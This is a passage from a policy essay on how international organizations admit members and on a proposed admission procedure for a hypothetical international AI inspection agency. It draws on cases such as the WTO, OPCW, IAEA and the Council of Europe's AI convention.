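Enforcement is the weakest part of most such promises. Each government needs the right to go to court without the other's further consent, and the court has to rule within months. North Macedonia waited three years for a judgment. The organization itself must also agree to disregard an objection that breaks the promise. Otherwise an applicant can win in court and still be refused admission, as North Macedonia was.

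Armenia made a broad promise not to obstruct Azerbaijan's accession to the WTO. It said it would not directly or indirectly impede or slow the process, or block the decision on it. But the promise was in a letter that the WTO took note of, while Armenia's trade commitments became part of its accession protocol and so were binding under WTO law. Probably no one could enforce the letter through a WTO case. Azerbaijan could not bring one because it is not a member, and Turkey gave up that right when it refused WTO relations with Armenia. Nobody has had to test the promise yet, because Azerbaijan, which applied in 1997, is still not on the WTO's list of members that have joined by accession.

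Croatia's record as an incumbent is less encouraging. In October 2011, two years after Slovenia stopped blocking Croatia's accession, the Croatian parliament declared that bilateral disputes should not obstruct its neighbours' path to the EU. Croatia later blocked Serbia in 2016 and Montenegro in 2024. It could say that both blocks concerned membership conditions, at least in part, and the declaration did not provide for anyone to judge whether that was true.

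An organization has the best chance of getting an enforceable promise from a country just before it joins, when it still needs every member's consent. Requiring such a promise does nothing about existing members' vetoes, and it treats newcomers as less than equal, an objection critics have raised to the EU's proposed safeguards.

### Joining without a vote

Open accession avoids the need for any promise. On 17 May 2018 Palestine deposited its document of accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention with the UN Secretary-General. Thirty days later it became the convention's 193rd party and a member of the OPCW. The United States, already a member, opposed Palestinian efforts to join international organizations but had no vote on this accession. In 2024 it vetoed Palestine's application to the UN.

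Statehood still mattered under this procedure, because the convention is open only to states. The Secretary-General, who receives the documents, follows the General Assembly's practice on which entities count as states. In November 2012 the Assembly had voted 138 to nine to give Palestine non-member observer state status. Palestine's entry into the OPCW therefore rested on an earlier majority decision in a body where no country has a veto. An applicant without that kind of support, such as Abkhazia, could not have joined in the same way.

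Under open accession, members have no chance to examine an applicant before it joins. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus and under the threat of American air strikes. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, when Syria was a member. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office.

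A selective organization might have rejected Syria in 2013, and that would probably have been a mistake. Because Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors could oversee the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. They would have had much less access if it had stayed out. The members also kept some control over who runs the organization, since they elect the 41 countries on its Executive Council.

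Inspecting a country after admission is a weaker safeguard when membership itself gives the country something dangerous. The OPCW mostly requires members to accept inspections and give up weapons, so a dishonest member gains little by joining. An export-control group, however, gives its members information about suspicious buyers and weapons technology, and later inspections cannot take back what a dishonest member has learned.

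### Matching the device to the dispute

Disputes over history are the hardest to handle separately, because the objector usually wants the applicant to change how it describes itself, and no tribunal or clause can do that on the applicant's behalf. Security disputes are also difficult, because an incumbent that fears an applicant may be worried about the membership itself. In that case the dispute is relevant to admission, and the incumbent should be able to raise it in the admission decision. The last column of the table therefore covers only bilateral security disputes that do not affect the organization's work.

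| Device | Trade | Territory | Recognition | History | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-application clause | Works well, because each pair of countries can switch its obligations off | Lets the applicant in but leaves the claim open | Works where the obligations are bilateral | Offers the objector little, since it wants a change of words | Works for bilateral dealings, but not for shared duties such as inspection |
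| Separate adjudication | Works well if a trade agreement covers the dispute | Works if the accession treaty makes the award enforceable | Rarely possible, since one side may deny that the other can be a party | Unsuitable, except for a specific treaty promise | Suits narrow legal claims, such as compensation for an attack |
| Neutral wording or a provisional name | Seldom needed | Works for practical matters such as customs | Works if the organization can admit the applicant without calling it a state | Can postpone the dispute, but fails if the objector insists on its own wording | Of little use, because the fear is not about words |
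| Advance promise not to object | Works if a court can enforce it and the organization will disregard a forbidden objection | Works on the same conditions | Needs wording that both governments can sign | Works on the same conditions as for trade, if the promise also covers substitute reasons | Needs an exception for new and serious threats |
| Open accession | Prevents the block | Prevents the block | Prevents the block once the depositary accepts the applicant as a state | Prevents the block | Prevents the block, but is safe only if membership gives access to nothing dangerous |

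## An admission procedure for an international AI agency

No global agency has the power to inspect frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the companies and data centres that produce them. If governments set one up, they can choose its admission procedure before any member has a veto to defend.

At the end of 2026 an international AI agency was still only a proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. In November Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that the development and release of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. On 3 December Karoum (2026), in *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture*, still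 described AI as outpacing the institutions meant to govern it. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, but neither can send inspectors.

### Who admits members to today's AI bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Its members can join freely, and so can the EU and eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text, including the United States, Japan and Israel. Every other state needs an invitation, which any existing party can veto.

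A Council of Europe (2025) guide for applicants explains the procedure. Under Article 31, the Committee of Ministers, on which the member governments sit, may invite an outside state to join only after the convention is in force and all the parties have consented. The committee then votes, and the members whose countries are parties must again agree unanimously. The convention was not yet in force when the guide appeared in January 2025.

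In practice, an applicant's foreign minister starts the process by sending a letter. The secretariat consults every Council of Europe member, including those that have not joined the convention, before it puts the request on the committee's agenda. A group of legal rapporteurs then examines the request and passes it to the committee. An invited state has five years to join.

China, one of the two leading AI countries, did not take part in the drafting, so it would need the consent of every party, however small, to join. Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, would too. Georgia signed the convention on the day it opened, and as a party it could again block Russia's admission on its own. But the convention has no inspectors, so the other parties would lose fairly little if one party kept a country out.

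The Global Partnership on AI, which brings governments and experts together to promote responsible AI, has 46 member countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. It started with fifteen members in 2020 and merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024, when all OECD countries became members. A country that joins the OECD would presumably join the partnership too, and any OECD member can veto a country's admission to the OECD. But India and Brazil belong to the partnership without belonging to the OECD, so an OECD veto does not automatically keep a country out of the partnership.

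China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, took in its first members without an admission decision. Twenty-nine countries became founding members by signing its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Iran, whose WTO application has been pending since 1996, signed two weeks later, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China became the first to ratify the agreement on 6 November, and three days later Xinhua reported 38 founding members.

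Russia was among the first signatories, and Georgia signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The two governments had disputed a seat in the WTO for five years, but they signed up to the same AI organization, apparently without needing each other's consent. The stakes were also much lower than at the WTO. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, describes WAICO as a platform for exchange that will not unnecessarily limit its members' AI development.

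The easy entry may not last, because founding members avoid incumbent vetoes only because there are no incumbents yet. Yicai notes that the agreement has provisions on membership and decision-making, but neither Yicai's summary nor Xinhua's gives the rule for admitting later applicants.

### What inspection changes

When one of these bodies refuses an applicant, the applicant usually loses more than the members do. If an AI agency had inspectors, the members could lose more, because a country outside the agency may escape inspection. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control, like nuclear disarmament, will fail without the means to check on commitments. A country with large data centres and no inspectors would leave a serious gap in those checks.

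An objector would give little weight to that gap. In the fishing example, the objector gained 20 from the concession and lost 5 by quarrelling with its partners, so a block was worth trying if the chance of success was above 25%. Suppose each of an agency's 60 members gains 2 from having the applicant under inspection. If the applicant refuses the demand and stays out, the objector also loses its own 2, which raises the chance it needs to only about 32%. The other 59 members together lose 118.

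The applicant may also have less to gain from joining. Membership in a trade organization was worth 100 to it, but joining an inspection agency means accepting unwelcome inspections. To a country with advanced AI companies, membership may be worth 10 or even have negative value, so that country will not give up fishing waters to get in. It may even welcome the veto, since it can stay outside and blame the objector.

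The opposite danger is that a new member learns too much. Inspectors might see how a company trains its models and how well it protects their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If members received detailed inspection reports, a hostile government could join to read them.

Suppose such a leak would do the members 300 units of harm. Inspecting the applicant is worth 120 units to them in total, so admitting it with full access to the reports benefits them only if the chance of a leak is below 40%. If members receive only the inspectors' conclusions, a leak might do 30 units of harm, and admission would benefit them even if a leak were certain. The figures are invented, but the reasoning suggests that the agency should control access to information separately from membership.

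The IAEA works roughly this way. Its model safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, limits detailed inspection data to the staff who need it and to the Board of Governors. The IAEA also separates inspection from membership by inspecting countries under safeguards agreements that can outlast their membership. North Korea left the organization in 1994, but IAEA inspectors stayed at its Yongbyon nuclear site until the end of 2002.

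### A procedure for sixty members

The table sets out an admission procedure for a hypothetical 60-member agency. It combines rules that worked in other organizations with fixes for rules that failed, and no government has tested the combination.

| Stage | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The applicant applies in writing and lets inspectors in from then on | Day 0 |
| Evidence | Members send the secretariat any evidence that bears on the conditions of membership | Day 60 |
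| Technical report | The secretariat finds, condition by condition, whether the applicant qualifies | Day 180 |
| Response | Any member may appeal against a finding or file a written rejection | Day 270 |
| Review | An independent panel decides the appeals and, if 40 or more members have rejected the applicant, checks their reasons | Day 330 |
| Entry | The applicant becomes a member unless an appeal succeeds or at least 40 valid rejections remain | Day 330, or day 270 if nothing went to the panel |

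Inspections begin when a country applies, so the members can check its data centres while they debate its admission. This gives a member less leverage from delaying the decision, since delay no longer leaves the sites unchecked. The procedure has deadlines partly because an applicant could withdraw its consent to inspection if the process took too long.

The treaty would contain a closed list of four conditions:

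- The applicant is a state, or a government with full control over the AI companies and data centres in its territory.
- It has an inspection agreement in force, and inspectors have been able to visit every site they asked to see.
- Its law makes companies report large training runs and gives a named authority the power to stop them.
- It has passed an audit of how it would protect the agency's confidential information.

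The UN's list failed partly because members could claim that almost any applicant they disliked was not "peace-loving". These conditions are narrower, and an examiner can check most of them by visiting a site or reading a statute. They require neither good relations with neighbours nor democracy, so a dictatorship could qualify. Some members would find that hard to accept, but a training run in a dictatorship can be as dangerous as one anywhere else.

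Two-thirds of the members could change the list, but the change would apply only to later applications. Otherwise a member could persuade the others to add a condition halfway through an application, as Bulgaria did with North Macedonia.

The secretariat would send its technical report straight to the members. No working party would have to adopt it, because that step gave Georgia a veto over Russia's admission. The review period would pause only if the applicant withheld access or failed a condition, not because a member wanted more time. If the secretariat missed its deadline, outside examiners would take over and finish within 60 days. Silence from members would count as consent, but no applicant could join without a favourable technical finding on every condition.

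At the decision stage, the agency would use a reverse vote with a high threshold, admitting an applicant unless 40 of the 60 members rejected it in writing. Abstentions and absences would not count towards the 40. The advantage over an ordinary two-thirds vote is greatest when members belong to rival camps. Suppose 25 members usually follow the United States, 20 follow China and 15 follow neither. If admission took 40 votes in favour, the American camp could block any applicant it disliked, and the Chinese camp would need one more vote to do the same. Under the reverse vote, the American camp would have to win over all 15 unaligned members, and the Chinese camp would need those 15 and five of its rivals.

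Each rejection would have to name one of the four conditions and explain what the secretariat got wrong. A panel of five people, drawn by lot from a list the members had elected in advance, would discard any rejection that named no condition or offered no credible evidence. Nationals of the applicant and of the leading objector could not serve on it. If 44 members rejected an applicant, for example, and 14 of them complained only about a border, the remaining 30 rejections would be too few to keep the applicant out. If the panel missed its deadline, the secretariat's findings would stand.

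A lone objector could never reach 40 rejections, but it might be right, so it could appeal once against each of the secretariat's findings. The panel could hear intelligence in private. If the objector persuaded the panel that the auditors had overlooked a flaw in the applicant's data protection, for example, the application would stop until the applicant had fixed the flaw. An objector with a grievance but no evidence could delay the admission by 60 days at most.

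Finally, members could opt out of some dealings with a newcomer, along the lines of the non-application clause in Article XIII of the WTO agreement. They could refuse the newcomer joint research projects, staff exchanges and technical information beyond what the agency sends to everyone. They could not suspend inspections, warnings about dangerous incidents or limits on training, because those duties protect all members. Each opt-out would end after five years unless the member renewed it, so that it would not linger as the GATT refusals against Japan did.

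### Refusing an inspector

A government might oppose an applicant mainly because it does not want that country's nationals inside its laboratories. It could address that objection more narrowly by refusing particular inspectors.

The IAEA lets countries reject individual inspectors. Under the model safeguards agreement, the IAEA tells a country the name, nationality and qualifications of each inspector it proposes to send, and the country has 30 days to respond. The country can also withdraw its acceptance later. If it refuses someone, the IAEA has to propose another inspector. The only check is that the director general can take repeated refusals to the Board of Governors if they impede inspections.

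Iran showed how a government can misuse this right. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors after the United States, Britain, France and Germany criticized it at the IAEA Board. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors in Iran. He conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted this, but called it disproportionate and unprecedented.

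An AI agency should therefore let a member refuse inspectors without giving reasons, up to a limit. Each member might have to accept at least three-quarters of the inspectors in every specialism, such as chips, computer security or model testing. A limit on total refusals would not be enough, because a government could use them all on the few people who understood its most sensitive work. Removing a third of the experts in a field, as Iran did, would break this rule.

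The agency would also need a wide mix of nationalities. If it had 40 specialists in model testing and 15 were American, China could refuse only ten of them and would have to admit the other five. If no country could supply more than six of the 40, China could refuse every American and still have four refusals left.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a country remove an inspector from a team once the country has been notified of the visit. An AI agency should copy this rule, because otherwise a company could delete records or move a model while the agency looked for a replacement.

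### Georgia, Greece and Turkey again

If Georgia had opposed Russia's entry under this procedure, it would have lost, and Russia would have become a member within 330 days. Who staffs the crossings at the Psou river has nothing to do with the four conditions, and Georgia could hardly have found 39 other governments to reject Russia in writing. Georgia would not have obtained the agreement on monitoring trade.

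The dispute would be harder to resolve if it concerned a large data centre in Abkhazia. This is plausible, since cryptocurrency mining there has used enough electricity to strain the region's supply. If the treaty required each member to declare the sites "on its territory", Russia would omit the data centre because it regards Abkhazia as independent. Georgia would claim the site but could not get inspectors into it.

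The treaty could use status-neutral wording that requires each member to declare every site to which it can secure access. Russia could then list the data centre by its coordinates without contradicting its recognition of Abkhazia, and Georgia could put on record that the site was in Georgia. Inspectors would still have to travel there, and Georgian law forbids foreigners to enter Abkhazia from the Russian side. A similar question has stalled the trade corridor through South Ossetia. The treaty should therefore give inspectors the right to use whichever route is open, and governments should agree to this before they know which disputed site it will apply to first.

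Greece's objection to its neighbour's name would be easier to handle. The neighbour would join under the name it used at the UN. The treaty would apply that name to the agency's own documents and nameplates, and let every government, including the new member's, use any name it liked in its own papers. This would settle who had to use the provisional name, which Resolution 817 left unclear.

In NATO, Greece got the whole alliance to make its demand a condition of admission. Such solidarity would help Greece much less under this procedure. Even if 45 members rejected the applicant out of loyalty to Greece, each would have to connect the applicant's name with inspection, reporting laws, data protection or control of territory, and the panel would discard any rejection that failed to do so.

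The drawback of this result is that, without Greece's veto, the two countries might still be arguing about the name. An inspection agency should accept that drawback because its members need to see inside data centres more than they need to settle old disputes. A military alliance could reasonably decide otherwise.

Turkey's quarrel with Cyprus tests other parts of the design. Cyprus belongs to the UN, so it could join under its UN name while Turkey declared that it still did not recognise the Cypriot government. Turkey could opt out of joint projects and refuse Cypriot inspectors. But it would have to share warnings of dangerous incidents with Cyprus and declare any large data centre in northern Cyprus, where Turkish troops could secure access.

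The bigger danger comes after admission. If the AI agency needed consensus to approve its inspection plans or budget, either country could hold them up to hurt the other, and the admission rule would have achieved little. Those decisions therefore need majority votes as well. No procedure inside the agency could stop Turkey from retaliating in NATO.

### An applicant accused of copying models

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American AI models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). The technique is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. But distillation is common and not illegal in itself, and Chinese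 officials reportedly defended it in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

A country whose companies face this accusation might apply to join the agency, and the home government of the companies they allegedly copied might object. Whether the dispute is relevant to membership depends on which part of it that government bases its objection on.

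An American company's lost sales are irrelevant to whether an applicant should be admitted. A member with no AI companies of its own would not refuse the applicant for that reason. If the objector would drop its objection in return for licence fees, the objection is commercial and belongs in a court or in trade talks.

Confidentiality is a better argument. If the companies used false accounts to collect the outputs and their government helped them, even a member with no stake in the dispute might hesitate to trust that government with inspection reports. That bears directly on the fourth condition. But the accusation alone proves little about whether the government would leak secrets it has promised to keep, which is different from asking a commercial product millions of questions, even against its terms of use.

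The auditors should therefore examine how the applicant would handle the agency's information. They would ask which officials could open the files, whether the accused companies had access to those officials' systems, and whether anyone had ever been punished for misusing such data. If the objector could show that a ministry had received stolen model weights, the application should stop until the applicant had convincingly cut off that ministry's access to the agency's files. Evidence that a private company had distilled a model should not be enough to stop it.

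Distillation also raises a safety concern, but this is a reason for admission. A company can often distil a model with much less computation than the original needed, so the copy might fall below a reporting threshold based on computation. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. The agency's inspectors can look for such models only in countries that let them in. The third condition should therefore require companies to report any model they have distilled from a frontier model, whatever the size of the training run.

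On balance, the dispute is partly related to membership, and the procedure can address that part without refusing the applicant. The applicant joins if it passes the audit. The objector can opt out of technical exchanges with the new member, refuse the new member's inspectors, and continue its own lawsuit.

The case also shows a limit of the design. China is one of the two leading AI countries, so it would more likely be a founder of the agency than an applicant. A quarrel over distillation would then come up during the treaty negotiations, before there is an admission procedure to contain it. The United States and China would need some trust in each other first. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far they could verify each other's commitments on AI safety.

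### Vetoes, pretexts and later obstruction

The United States and China might refuse to join an agency in which neither could veto a new member. Each would have strong bargaining power, since the agency would be of limited use if either stayed out.

The IAEA's history suggests that major powers might join an AI agency without a veto over admission. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA in 1957, during the Cold War, though its statute gave neither such a veto. The statute instead reserves seats on the Board of Governors for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and an AI agency could do the same for the countries with the most advanced AI. The comparison is imperfect because the two superpowers did not have to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An AI agency would inspect the United States and China more than any other country, so they would want more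 protection.

Leading AI states could get much of that protection by controlling their own secrets. They could refuse individual inspectors, withhold technical information from a particular newcomer and insist that members receive conclusions without the details. If this were not enough, each leading AI state could have the right to postpone an admission once, for 180 days. That would allow time for diplomacy without letting the state hold out indefinitely for a concession.

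If the leading states still insisted on a full veto, the agency should keep inspecting any applicant that one of them had blocked. Blocked applicants would have no vote and would see no reports, so they might well refuse inspectors. But some would accept, perhaps to reassure their neighbours or to buy advanced chips, and the veto would then do less damage to everyone else. A leading state that lost a vote could also stop paying its dues, as the United States did at UNESCO. A reserve fund large enough to replace the biggest contribution for a year or two would keep the inspectors at work.

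Governments will certainly learn to present political objections as safety concerns. The panel only has to decide whether their claims about the applicant are true, so it doesn't need to discover their motives. It rejects false claims, and if a claim exposes a real flaw, the applicant has to fix it, which leaves the members better off even though the complaint was a pretext.

This works only if the conditions are easy to check. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but experts still disagree about how to tell whether an AI model is safe, and existing members could use a condition such as "adequate safety practices" to justify almost any objection. If Martin and Kelly are right that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier AI, drafters should be able to write conditions that name specific records, sites and tests. Where the science is too unsettled for that, they should leave the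 matter to inspections after entry.

Governments would also pressure the secretariat, since its findings decide so much. A large contributor might press for a lenient report on an ally. Publishing the findings, apart from confidential details, and letting any member appeal would both help, but neither would fully protect a weak secretariat. If the founders did not trust the secretariat, they would do better to let a simple majority of 31 reject an applicant, and accept that a large political bloc might sometimes use this power unfairly.

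Another drawback of the high threshold is that an applicant could enter even if 39 governments had rejected it, and some states admitted this way may later obstruct the agency. Strict entry rules would not reliably prevent this either, since Hungary obstructed the EU for years after passing a much longer examination. A better protection is to give members few opportunities to obstruct. A new member without a veto over budgets, inspections or later admissions could vote against them but could not block them alone.

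If a member turns inspectors away after joining, the other members should be able to suspend its vote and its access to information by a two-thirds majority, as the OPCW's members did with Syria. The suspended member would still have a duty to accept inspections. The agency would be little worse off than if it had never admitted that country, except for what the country had learned as a member. To limit what a country can learn this way, no member should see detailed technical findings until it has passed two yearly inspections. This rule should also cover the founders, or it would create the kind of second-class membership that critics see in the EU's plans for newcomers.

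A government might also join, learn what it could and leave. The treaty could require a year's notice of withdrawal, continue inspections during that year, and end the government's access to confidential files on the day it gives notice. These rules would not protect information the government had already read.
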